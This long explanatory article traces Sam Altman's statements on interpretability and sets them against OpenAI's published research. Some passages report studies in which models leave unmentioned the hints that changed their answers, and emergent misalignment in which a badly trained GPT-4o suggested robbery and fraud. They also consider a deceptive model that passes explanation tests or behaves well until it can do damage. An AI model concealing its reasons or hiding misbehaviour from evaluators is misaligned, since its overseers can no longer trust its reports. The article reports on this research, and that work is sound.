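# Sam Altman's public statements on OpenAI's interpretability progress

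## What interpretability is, and what Altman said about it in 2023 and January 2024

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by what happens inside the model. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has talked about it publicly since 2023, when he hoped it would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe. In May 2024 he conceded that OpenAI had not solved it, and in 2026 he discussed how far safety should determine the pace of new releases.

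A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with an encoded text to predict the next word. During training, the computer adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the predictions. No engineer writes down any rules. Chris Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, compares the trained model to a compiled program that never had source code. Anyone with the model's file can read every weight, but a weight only sets how strongly one part of the network affects another, and a reader can't interpret it without knowing what the two parts represent.

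Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability team before co-founding its rival Anthropic, gives an example from a network that classifies photographs. Some of its parts respond to windows and others to wheels. Each is a feature, a pattern of internal activity that stands for a recognisable concept. Weights connect them to another part, which detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The connected parts form a circuit, a set of parts that together carry out one identifiable computation.

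Most of a network is less tidy. Networks seem to hold more features than they have neurons (their basic units), so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call superposition. To separate the features, researchers train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the tangled activity into many features, with only a few active at once. Given the activity produced by a photo of a car, it would ideally return "window", "wheel" and little else. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* credits the start-up Goodfire with "breakthrough results" from the method, though this is a venture-capital firm's summary of what a founder told it.

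To learn why a model calls a picture a car, researchers can use behavioural testing, which means showing it thousands of pictures and recording its answers. This doesn't establish what the model will do with a picture nobody tried. If the model writes text, they can also read its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before its answer, which may or may not reflect how it reached that answer. Mechanistic interpretability studies the specific parts and steps inside the model that produce the answer. For example, researchers find the part that detects wheels, switch it off, and check whether the answer changes.

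### The Sohn conference, May 2023

Altman made his strongest claim for mechanistic interpretability to an audience of investors at the Sohn conference. Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, asked him whether any new discovery would meaningfully change his "P doom", slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Altman answered that most of the work remaining before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would raise or lower his estimate. Collison asked if he was watching for anything in particular.

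Speech-recognition software from AssemblyAI produced the transcript of the reply. Collison appears in it as "Carlson" and OpenAI in places as "open eyes", and the transcript has no speaker labels. Individual words may therefore be wrong, but the sequence of questions and answers makes it clear who is talking.

Altman began with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its simplest version, people look at two outputs and pick the better one, and training feeds their preferences back into the model. Two months earlier, in The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, he had described it as "how we align the model to what humans want it to do". At Sohn he still thought it was helpful and said it made models easier to use, but he did not think it was the right long-term solution, or one "we can rely on". He said you really want to understand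 the internals well enough to point to the circuit, or the set of artificial neurons, where something is happening, and "tweak" it so that the model's performance changes robustly. He said that if people could get mechanistic interpretability to work reliably, "everybody's P doom would go down a lot".

He did not explain why, but a likely reason is that human feedback acts on a model's outputs. During training, a model that behaves well because it pursues what its developers intend could produce the same outputs, and get the same ratings, as one that behaves well only because raters reward it. Someone who could read the models' circuits might tell them apart, and someone who could adjust the circuits might repair the second model, whereas more feedback would improve only its outward behavior.

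Later in the conversation, Collison asked whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had been fitted too closely to the problems in its training data. Altman thought the base model had not, but said OpenAI understood the RLHF process less well and "may be doing more like brain damage" to the model than it realised. This was a further argument for interpretability, though perhaps an unintended one, because it meant OpenAI could not say with confidence what its main alignment method did to the inside of the model.

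The weak point of the claim is its "if". Three months before Sohn, Olah had said that reverse-engineering any interesting network was probably harder than reverse-engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, with no prior knowledge of it. He also recalled a longtime colleague telling him that all interpretability research was "bullshit". He and his colleagues did understand the curve detectors in an image network called InceptionV1 well enough to rewrite the whole circuit from scratch. But language models have a lot more superposition than image networks, and Olah warned that until researchers understand its structure, there is always "the potential for unknown behaviors" to turn up suddenly. Being able to point to a circuit helps little if nobody has found the dangerous one.

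"Everybody" also seems too strong. A person who mainly fears that criminals or governments will misuse a well-behaved model would gain much less from understanding its circuits. Altman partly allowed for this when he broke off mid-sentence to say there was "a whole bunch of things beyond that". The safeguard he proposed earlier in the same conversation did not depend on interpretability. He wanted a global agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, to audit the most powerful systems and require them to pass safety evaluations before release. In practice, developers' safety evaluations mostly test a model's behaviour.

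Collison then asked whether enough interpretability work was happening, and Altman said no. He blamed a shortage of people doing technical work, and complained that most people who say they are worried about AI safety spend their days saying so on Twitter. He suggested that philanthropists give grants to single researchers or small groups, including students, and estimated that a smart physicist could become a productive AI researcher in about six months. He said OpenAI was "certainly shifting a lot more effort" and more technical people to this work, though by then he was talking about technical safety work in general. He gave no number and did not say how many of these people would study the inside of models.

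Two months later OpenAI announced Superalignment, a project on how to align AI systems much smarter than people, with Jan Leike as one of its leaders. The podcast 80,000 Hours lists three ways in which Leike expected AI to help solve alignment: mechanistic interpretability, generalization (how training on some cases carries over to others) and scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided). In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he counted progress in interpretability among the "really big, high level questions" that he hoped an AI system would one day work on. That fits what Altman said at Sohn about moving effort to safety. It also means that Leike regarded the decisive step, getting interpretability to work, as an open question that AI might have to help answer.

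### Bill Gates's podcast, recorded in 2023

Altman sounded more confident with Bill Gates. Gates published their conversation on 11 January 2024, but Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT* points out that Gates recorded it before OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated Altman in November 2023. Altman therefore made the statement closer to the time of Sohn than the publication date suggests.

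Gates was puzzled that one can know all the numbers in the model and watch it multiply them, yet still not be able to say where Shakespeare is encoded. He asked whether Altman thought "we'll gain an understanding of the representation". "A hundred percent," Altman replied, according to the speaker-labelled English transcript in Wallstreetcn's *比尔·盖茨对话OpenAI Altman*. Altman said that gaining such an understanding of a human brain is very hard, because nobody is going to slice one up to watch its connections change, but he said of the model that "this we can perfectly x-ray". He praised existing work on interpretability and expected more to follow. He thought people would be able to understand these networks, although they are vast and "our current understanding is low".

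The x-ray comparison covers only OpenAI's access to its models, which was never in doubt. OpenAI can record every number in its models at every step, but it lacks a way to interpret them. Altman seemed to feel this himself, because a moment later he called it "even less satisfying" to admit ignorance about numbers that one can supposedly test at will.

Gates then said he was pretty sure that "within the next five years, we'll understand it", and that this understanding would allow far better training efficiency and accuracy. Altman said "A hundred percent" a second time. Taken alone, the phrase could cover both the date and the benefits, but everything he said next concerned the benefits, and he never returned to the five-year forecast. He said that in the history of technology, someone often makes an empirical discovery with no idea why it works, and others improve it greatly once the science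 is understood. His example was GPT-1, an early OpenAI model that one researcher built more or less by himself without deeply understanding it. The scaling laws came later and let OpenAI predict how much better a larger model would be. (This is a different kind of understanding from the one Gates had asked about, since scaling laws forecast how well a model will perform without explaining its internal steps.)

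Altman most likely agreed about the benefits but did not respond to the date. Gates made the forecast that runs to late 2028. Altman's own prediction, in his first answer, has no date.

Second-hand accounts have blurred this exchange. Slashdot's *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'* omits the first "A hundred percent" and the admission that current understanding is low, then runs the rest of that answer into Gates's forecast. As a result, the remaining "hundred percent" reads like a promise of success within five years. Sharma (2024), in *The Scary Part About AI is …*, a post on a training company's blog, directly attributes the five-year forecast to Altman.

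The purpose of the research had also changed. At Sohn it was supposed to make catastrophe less likely, while in the conversation with Gates the expected benefits were efficiency, accuracy and better products. Altman told Gates that the little OpenAI did understand had already been "very helpful in improving these things". The two purposes overlap, but knowledge that makes training more efficient also brings more powerful models sooner, including ones whose circuits nobody has traced. When the conversation turned to the largest risks, Altman again proposed inspectors for the biggest computing clusters, with safety audits and tests during training and before deployment, but did not mention interpretability.

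### Davos, January 2024

Later in January, Altman sat on a panel at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. The moderator, Fareed Zakaria of CNN, said that trust usually comes from understanding how a thing works, and that AI engineers struggle to explain why a network does what it does. He asked whether they would eventually be able to explain it, or whether people would simply have to "trust the black box".

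In the rush transcript of CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2024), Altman began his answer by saying that people forgive mistakes by other people much more readily than mistakes by computers. He guessed that self-driving cars would therefore have to be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers before the public accepted them, and he expected the same for other AI systems. Then he said that what it means "to verify or understand what's going on" would differ a little from what people now imagine. He could not look into Zakaria's brain and follow a hundred trillion synapses, but he could ask Zakaria to explain his reasoning and decide whether it sounded reasonable. AI systems, he said, would also be able to explain "the steps from A to B" in ordinary language. *Davos 2024* (Whiting, 2024), the Forum's own account of the session, includes an ending that the CNN transcript lacks, in which Altman says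 people can judge those steps "even if we're not looking into it to see each connection".

In the CNN transcript, the sentence "You're not a black box to me", which comes right after Altman's remark about synapses, is probably part of his list of things he could not say. The next sentence begins with "But" and turns to what he can do, which is ask. On this reading, people are black boxes too, and we manage to trust them anyway. The sentence is easy to misquote because the transcript punctuates it as a separate statement, as if Altman found other people transparent.

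With Gates, Altman had used the human brain to show the advantage of studying a machine, since we can look inside a model, as if by x-ray, in a way we can't with a brain. At Davos he used the same comparison to reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that we can get by with a model's explanations because we get by with other people's. He no longer mentioned the x-ray or a circuit that one could find and adjust.

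One can still hold both views. Collison had asked about catastrophe, whereas Zakaria's examples were driving a car, writing a paper and filling in a medical form. For a medical form, an explanation that a doctor can check against the patient's records may be enough, even if the network reached its answer another way. According to Whiting, Altman also told the Davos audience that current alignment techniques would not scale to much more powerful systems and that "we're going to need to invent new things", which is close to what he had said about RLHF at Sohn.

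The difference between these views matters when the worry is whether the model is honest. A model's explanation is an output, and RLHF shapes it like any other. Raters who like a reasonable-sounding account will reward one whether or not it describes what the network did. People also invent reasons for what they do, but we have known them for years and can usually guess at their motives from our own. The test Altman offered at Davos was whether the steps sound good to the listener, and a deceptive model could pass it. The standard he set at Sohn was much harder to fake because it required finding the circuit, changing it and seeing the behaviour change.

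Altman also did not say whether he meant the reasoning a model writes before it answers or an explanation it gives afterwards. Researchers would have to test by experiment whether either is truthful, and this question became central to the argument over his interview in Geneva that May.

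## The Geneva interview of May 2024 and the argument over it

On 30 May 2024, Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, interviewed Altman by video at AI for Good, a summit that the United Nations' telecommunications agency holds in Geneva. Both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team had left two weeks earlier, and the company had just begun training its next large model.

Diplo, a foundation that trains diplomats, published a software-generated transcript of the interview in *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024). Diplo warns that the transcript may be inaccurate, and it does contain some errors, such as "Chat2BT" for ChatGPT at one point. However, press reports from the following days quote most of the important sentences in nearly the same words.

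### What Altman said

Thompson began with Altman's Sohn answer from the year before, in which Altman had hoped that mechanistic interpretability would make everybody less worried about catastrophe. Thompson slightly misremembered this as a wish to understand "what is happening with one neuron", and added an example. He said a model should be able to teach chemistry without teaching anyone to make a chemical weapon, and that ideally its developers would ensure this "in the guts" and not only at the interface. He asked whether that was the right way to think about it and whether OpenAI had solved the problem.

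Altman said that safety would take a package of methods, and that interpretability seemed "a useful thing to understand". His next statement, "We certainly have not solved interpretability", made the headlines. He said that several pieces of work excited him, but that none had come close to solving the problem. He thought that the more people understood about what happens in the models, the better, and that this could help developers "make and verify safety claims". This was a smaller role than he had given interpretability at Sohn.

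Thompson asked Altman: if OpenAI didn't understand what was happening, "isn't that an argument to not keep releasing new, more powerful models?" Altman replied that we don't understand Thompson's brain neuron by neuron either, but we know he can follow rules and we can ask him to explain why he thinks something. He said there were other ways to understand a system, and that the behaviour of these systems was "extremely well characterized". He added that many people in the field, including him, had been surprised by how quickly developers had got them to be "generally considered safe and robust", at least by the standards of a new technology. Thompson responded with a joke and did not press the point.

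The interviewer asked whether there had been any real breakthroughs in interpretability. Altman named the "Golden Gate Bridge model" from Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic's researchers had found a feature for the bridge inside their model Claude and strengthened it, after which Claude mentioned the bridge in answers about almost anything. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, calls the result "delightful". It is close to what Altman had wanted at Sohn, but it involved only one harmless feature. To remove a model's knowledge of chemical weapons, developers would have to find every part that holds some of it. Altman mentioned no result from OpenAI, which published its own paper on the same kind of method a week later.

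### How the press reported it

Futurism's *Sam Altman Admits That OpenAI Doesn't Actually Understand How Its AI Works* (2024) said that Altman "was stumped" when Thompson asked how the models work internally. Thompson had asked something narrower, whether OpenAI could control what a model knows from the inside, and Altman clearly said no. The article's text is more careful than its headline, explaining that OpenAI cannot yet trace an output back to the decisions that produced it.

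Inquirer's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn't understand how AI works* (2024), which retells a report from the news site Observer, changed more. In its version, Altman "meandered" until he said "These systems [are] generally considered safe and robust", and only then compared models with brains, whereas in the transcript the comparison comes first. The bracketed "are" turns a remark about how far developers had come into a flat assurance. The article keeps his point about verifying safety claims but leaves out the Golden Gate model and the statement that the systems' behaviour is well characterised. Without that statement he seems merely evasive, although he had given Thompson an argument.

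### The comparison with brains

Altman's argument has roughly these steps:

1. Nobody understands a person's brain neuron by neuron, yet we trust people, because they can follow rules and explain their thinking.
2. We can get to know an AI system in the same ways, and its behaviour is already well characterised.
3. People generally consider the existing systems safe and robust.
4. So a developer may go on releasing stronger models before anyone understands their internals.

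He left the fourth step unsaid, but without it the reply doesn't answer Thompson's question.

He was right that people trust many things without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain. Altman had compared models with medicine at a Microsoft event nine days earlier, according to Inquirer's *OpenAI says AI is 'safe enough' as scandals raise concerns* (2024). *Behind the Curtain* (2025), an Axios column that quotes his Geneva admission, reports that AI companies also say you don't need to fully understand a technology to tame or trust it.

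A pharmacy, though, sells the same drug that the trials tested. A stronger model is closer to a new drug, and steps 2 and 3 concern models that OpenAI had already released. Earlier in the interview Altman had said he expected the next model to be "hugely better in some areas" and surprisingly little better in others, as had happened with every previous model. If developers can't predict where a model will improve, the last model's good record is only a partial guide to how the next will behave. Altman had also made a weaker claim at the Microsoft event, where he said that people generally consider GPT-4 robust and safe enough "for a wide variety of uses". In Geneva he left out both "enough" and the reference to uses.

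The problem has persisted since GPT-4. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, states that developers still cannot guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

The first step has the same problem as his comparison at Davos, because we can guess at other people's motives from our own, but not at a model's. Later in the Geneva interview, Altman himself called it a mistake to assume that AI systems think like humans, and said he tries to regard them as "an alien intelligence". That seems wise, but it removes much of the reason to trust a model as we would a person. Brains and models also aren't equally obscure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think advanced AI will probably kill everyone. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds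 It, Everyone Dies*, argues that neuroscientists know more about AI researchers' brains than the researchers know about their AIs. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but neuroscientists have had far longer to study their subject.

### Whether models explain themselves truthfully

Altman's other reason for trust was that we can ask a model to explain itself. Researchers have since tested how far these explanations can be believed, with mixed results.

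Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports which features were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Two paths worked in parallel, one producing a rough estimate of the sum and the other its exact last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anyone who judged that explanation by whether it sounded right would have accepted it. The researchers guess that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations but had to work out for itself how to add. Their tracing method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so it may also use other paths to reach the sum.

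Yudkowsky describes a similar case. Many models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, and they defended the wrong answer when users asked why. The research lab Transluce looked inside a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, and found strong activity in parts of the model that otherwise respond to dates, Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. In all of these, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity linked with dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer.

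Improper influence on an answer is harder to notice than wrong arithmetic. Anthropic tested for it in 2025 by giving reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39%.

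Young repeated the test on 12 models with freely downloadable weights, using 498 questions and hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model itself in a supposed earlier conversation, and a third to a stolen answer key. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Among the hints, the rate was highest for the stolen key (79.4%) and lowest for the model's supposed earlier answer (35.5%).

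Much of this apparent improvement on 25% may come from differences between the tests. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, which scored 39% in the first and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that his blunter hints, more lenient grading and possible updates to the model explain the gap. A second way of grading the same answers raised his overall figure to 82.6%.

A rougher keyword count compared the chain of thought with the final answer that a user would read. Mentions of the hint appeared in 93% of the chains of thought from OpenAI's own open model, GPT-OSS-120B, and in none of its answers. Young thinks models "systematically suppress" such admissions. But the prompt asked only for one answer, not for reasons, so I think the omission is weak evidence of concealment.

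*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also objects to the whole design, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider an option it had dismissed, and the reasons it then writes down could be its real ones.

The best evidence for Altman's side comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a model's explanations help predict its decisions. Eighteen models made decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained them. Other models then predicted what each model would decide in a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. They made 11% to 37% fewer errors with the explanation, depending on the model. Explanations written by an outside model helped less, even when that model was stronger, which suggests that models have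 some knowledge of themselves.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

Better models may not solve this problem. Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the leading companies' models, and Young found almost none among open models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), however, found that larger models were more accurate at identifying which changes to a text would alter their decisions. It also found that some prompts made explanations more convincing without making them more faithful.

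*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that more tests of this kind cannot settle the matter. A model explains an answer in a separate computation after giving it, and that computation may not use whatever caused the answer. If the explanation leaves out a cause, we can't tell from the text whether the model didn't use that cause or used it without naming it. Researchers have to examine the model's internals to find out. Altman offered explanations as a substitute for understanding the internals, but on this argument we need some of that understanding to know which explanations to believe. Mayne and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem, because an explanation that improves predictions is useful whatever produced it, but the method does so only for cases similar to the ones they tried.

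People misreport their reasons as well. In a 1977 study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings tended to take the one furthest to the right, praised its quality, and denied that its position had mattered. So Altman could fairly say that critics hold models to a standard that humans fail. But when the stakes are high, we don't rely on people's accounts of themselves. Banks have auditors, and courts look for evidence beyond the defendant's word. AI companies have few comparable checks so far. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests of whether its models' reasoning is faithful, although OpenAI and Anthropic both publish some.

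### The resignations and Altman's defence

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with company co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had publicly explained why he left. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI's Altman Sidesteps Questions About Governance, Johansson at UN AI Summit* quotes his charge that the company let safety "take a backseat to shiny products". He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had at times struggled to get computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never delivered it. The company dissolved the team that month.

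Thompson told Altman that everyone in the hall was now on his airplane and asked him to convince them that the wing wouldn't fall off. Altman pointed to the models OpenAI had released. He said that in the days of GPT-3 people had doubted anyone could make such systems safe, and that a few years later OpenAI had put one out "at this standard". This is real evidence about GPT-4, which he said hundreds of millions of people were using. It does not answer Leike, because his team worked on AI much smarter than people, which had no record to look at.

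Altman also said that moving the Superalignment staff closer to the research teams would be "a very positive development". He had given his reason a few minutes earlier, when Thompson asked him about a proposal by the technology critic Tristan Harris that companies spend a dollar on safety for every dollar they spend on making models more powerful. Altman said he didn't know what that meant. He said that users want a model to do the task and do no harm, and that much of the same engineering serves both purposes.

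That is true of human feedback but less true of interpretability, where a company can count the researchers and the machines. OpenAI evidently thought it could measure safety work when it promised Superalignment a fifth of its computing power. Mixing the teams may well spread knowledge about safety, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to see how much a company spends on safety work.

Altman made his general case for releasing models later, when asked about regulation. Under its policy of iterative deployment, OpenAI releases successive models and learns from their use. Altman said that society "does not work on a whiteboard", so developers should make their systems safe, release them, and watch how people and the technology change each other. The launch of ChatGPT supports him, because only release showed what people would do with it. He told Thompson that OpenAI had regarded it as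 a low-key research preview and did not expect what happened, although the underlying model had been available for about eight months.

The same story also raises doubts about how well a company can know its systems before release. Learning from use works only for faults that show up while they are still small enough to correct. A model that behaved well until it had the chance to do serious damage would have a perfect record before then.

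Most of the prominent critics of 2024 did not base their case on Altman's admission. Leike had resigned before Altman made it. On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter that asked AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks without retaliation, but did not mention interpretability. William Saunders, who had worked on interpretability at OpenAI, complained about pace and testing in general, telling a US Senate subcommittee that September that the company had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour.

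The admission mattered more to people arguing about what the industry knows. Axios used it to show that the companies concede the point. Yudkowsky and Soares's website cites Altman's acknowledgement, without quoting it, to dispute the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's claim to the British Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. The site also quotes Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, who said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work".

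## What OpenAI's researchers had published, and what the company had released

Leo Gao worked on three of the four main interpretability papers that OpenAI published between 2023 and 2025. Together, the papers support his and Altman's 2024 statements that researchers don't yet understand these models. They also show some progress, most of it after the Geneva interview.

### From neurons to features

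The first paper, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), appeared on 9 May 2023, the month of the Sohn conference. The researchers had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. GPT-4 read passages of text alongside a record of one neuron's activity and wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to respond to. It then predicted the neuron's activity on other passages using only that description, and the researchers scored the description by how well the predictions matched the actual activity.

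According to OpenAI's post of the same title, a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more. The vast majority scored poorly, and the method worked worse on larger models. Even a high-scoring description could be inaccurate. One neuron responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covered every use of "stop" still scored well. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), a paper by outside researchers, found high error rates even among the most confident descriptions. The descriptions also left out how each neuron affects the rest of the network. OpenAI admitted that it had "a long way to go" before such techniques could reveal dishonesty. When Altman was telling investors about finding and adjusting circuits, his company's newest paper described single neurons in an old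 model.

The second paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), came out on 6 June 2024, a week after Geneva, and dealt with GPT-4 itself. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on the activity at one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network. For each piece of text, the autoencoder rebuilt the original activity from only a small, fixed number of its strongest features. When the researchers put the rebuilt activity back into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

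Prediction improves only slowly as computing power grows, so the 10% figure doesn't mean that the features miss nine-tenths of GPT-4. It is still more informative than the 98.2% that the same autoencoder scored on a more common measure. That measure compares the rebuilt activity with no activity at all, and removing the activity damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good. The 10% figure shows that the reconstruction loses much of the improvement a developer gets from using ten times as much computing power.

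Even a good reconstruction would not be an explanation. Many of the features, especially in GPT-4, did not respond to a single clear concept. The researchers used passages of only 64 tokens (words or parts of words), which may be too short to bring out the model's most interesting behaviour. *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's post accompanying the paper, added that a full map of a leading model might need billions or trillions of features. With such a map, the researchers would still have to work out how the model computes and uses each feature.

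The post also says that people can't reason about AI safety as they do about car safety, where engineers design the parts and can assess each one. A week earlier, Altman had defended further releases by saying that the models' behaviour was extremely well characterised. He may have been right about the behaviour, but behavioural testing alone does not give the kind of assurance his researchers were describing. The paper came from the Superalignment team's interpretability group. Leike and Sutskever are among the paper's authors, and the acknowledgements thank another manager for supporting the work after the two had left.

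### An early warning from inside GPT-4o

OpenAI's strongest evidence for the practical value of interpretability came a year later, from a study of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave harmfully in other areas. Other researchers had discovered the effect by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training models on bad advice about several subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

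To find the cause, the researchers used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activity before and after the bad training. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, strengthened each one, and checked whether the model began to misbehave. The feature with the strongest effect was one they called the "toxic persona", which normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the badly trained models behave better. The researchers think that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice of any kind then made it more likely to play one.

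This is close to what Altman had hoped for at Sohn, except that the researchers adjusted a feature rather than a circuit. They say they have a limited understanding of how such features produce behaviour.

The researchers also mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona was already noticeably more active, but behavioural tests found no misalignment. Misbehaviour showed up in those tests at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The researchers could therefore see a warning sign inside the model that behavioural testing missed, which weakens Altman's Geneva argument.

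Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, another model could readily recognise it, and they had a copy of GPT-4o from just before the bad training to compare with. When they ranked features without using the behavioural tests, the toxic persona was still among the top 100, but someone would have had to go through the list and guess which ones mattered. Further training on 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment, and this repair didn't depend on the feature.

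Two later studies extended the result. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) estimated how much each feature contributed to bad answers compared with good answers to the same prompt, because the features that change most during training aren't necessarily the ones that cause the bad behaviour. This method doesn't need an earlier copy of the model for comparison. The same "provocative" feature ranked first in a model that had become broadly malicious and in another that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. Outside OpenAI, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) showed that the effect isn't limited to GPT-4o. It found similar features in four models with freely downloadable weights, and strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up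 to 62%.

### A circuit that people can read in full

In the fourth paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained new models to be easier to understand. They forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed every part the model could do without. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

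In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text. Python requires text that opens with a single quotation mark to end with a single one, and likewise for double marks. The model does this in four steps:

1. When it reads the opening mark, one neuron in the first layer becomes active for either kind of mark. A second neuron gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
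2. At the end of the text, an attention head (a component that brings information forward from earlier words) uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, ignoring everything in between.
3. The attention head copies the second neuron's value to the current position.
4. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value makes it predict a single one.

The full circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. The model could still do the task when the researchers froze the rest of the network at its average activity, but it did badly when they disabled these parts.

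The researchers used a second circuit to predict a mistake by the model. The model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

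Results like these are the closest OpenAI has come to the standard Altman set at Sohn, but only for very small models. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. They found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas even the GPT-2 model in the 2023 paper has about 1.5 billion weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that their method can't fully explain a leading model and that training one this way isn't feasible. They hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and to use small sparse models to study narrow behaviours, such as deception, in ordinary models.

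Part of the difficulty comes from how ordinary models are built. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), outside researchers could explain a large share of the individual weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones.

### The models explained and the models sold

OpenAI does not appear to have published a major new interpretability paper in 2026. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* was presented again that year at the machine-learning conference ICML, with the same limit on size. Over the same period, the company went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

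| Altman's statements | OpenAI's interpretability papers | Major model releases |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023: reliable mechanistic interpretability would lower everybody's "P doom" | May 2023: Bills and colleagues describe neurons in GPT-2 | March 2023: GPT-4 |
| January 2024: people can judge an AI's explanations without seeing inside it<br>May 2024: "We certainly have not solved interpretability" | June 2024: Gao and colleagues extract 16 million features from GPT-4 | May 2024: GPT-4o<br>September 2024: o1-preview |
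| — | June 2025: Wang and colleagues find the toxic persona in GPT-4o<br>November 2025: Gao and colleagues trace circuits in small sparse models | August 2025: GPT-5 |
| 2026: safety should set the pace of releases | No major new paper found | September 2026: GPT-6 Astra<br>November 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra |

Altman may have spoken about interpretability in 2025, despite the dash for that year. OpenAI's posts on the neuron, GPT-4 and sparse-circuit papers don't mention him, but he may have commented on the papers elsewhere.

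OpenAI's interpretability research lagged behind its releases, but the larger gap was in how much the researchers could explain. They published the toxic persona result on GPT-4o 13 months after the model's release, when OpenAI was still offering it. They traced a whole circuit only in tiny models built for the purpose. In GPT-4 and GPT-4o, they found features at one layer and mostly didn't know how the model computed or used them. On the published evidence, Altman's Geneva admission was accurate and still describes OpenAI's position.

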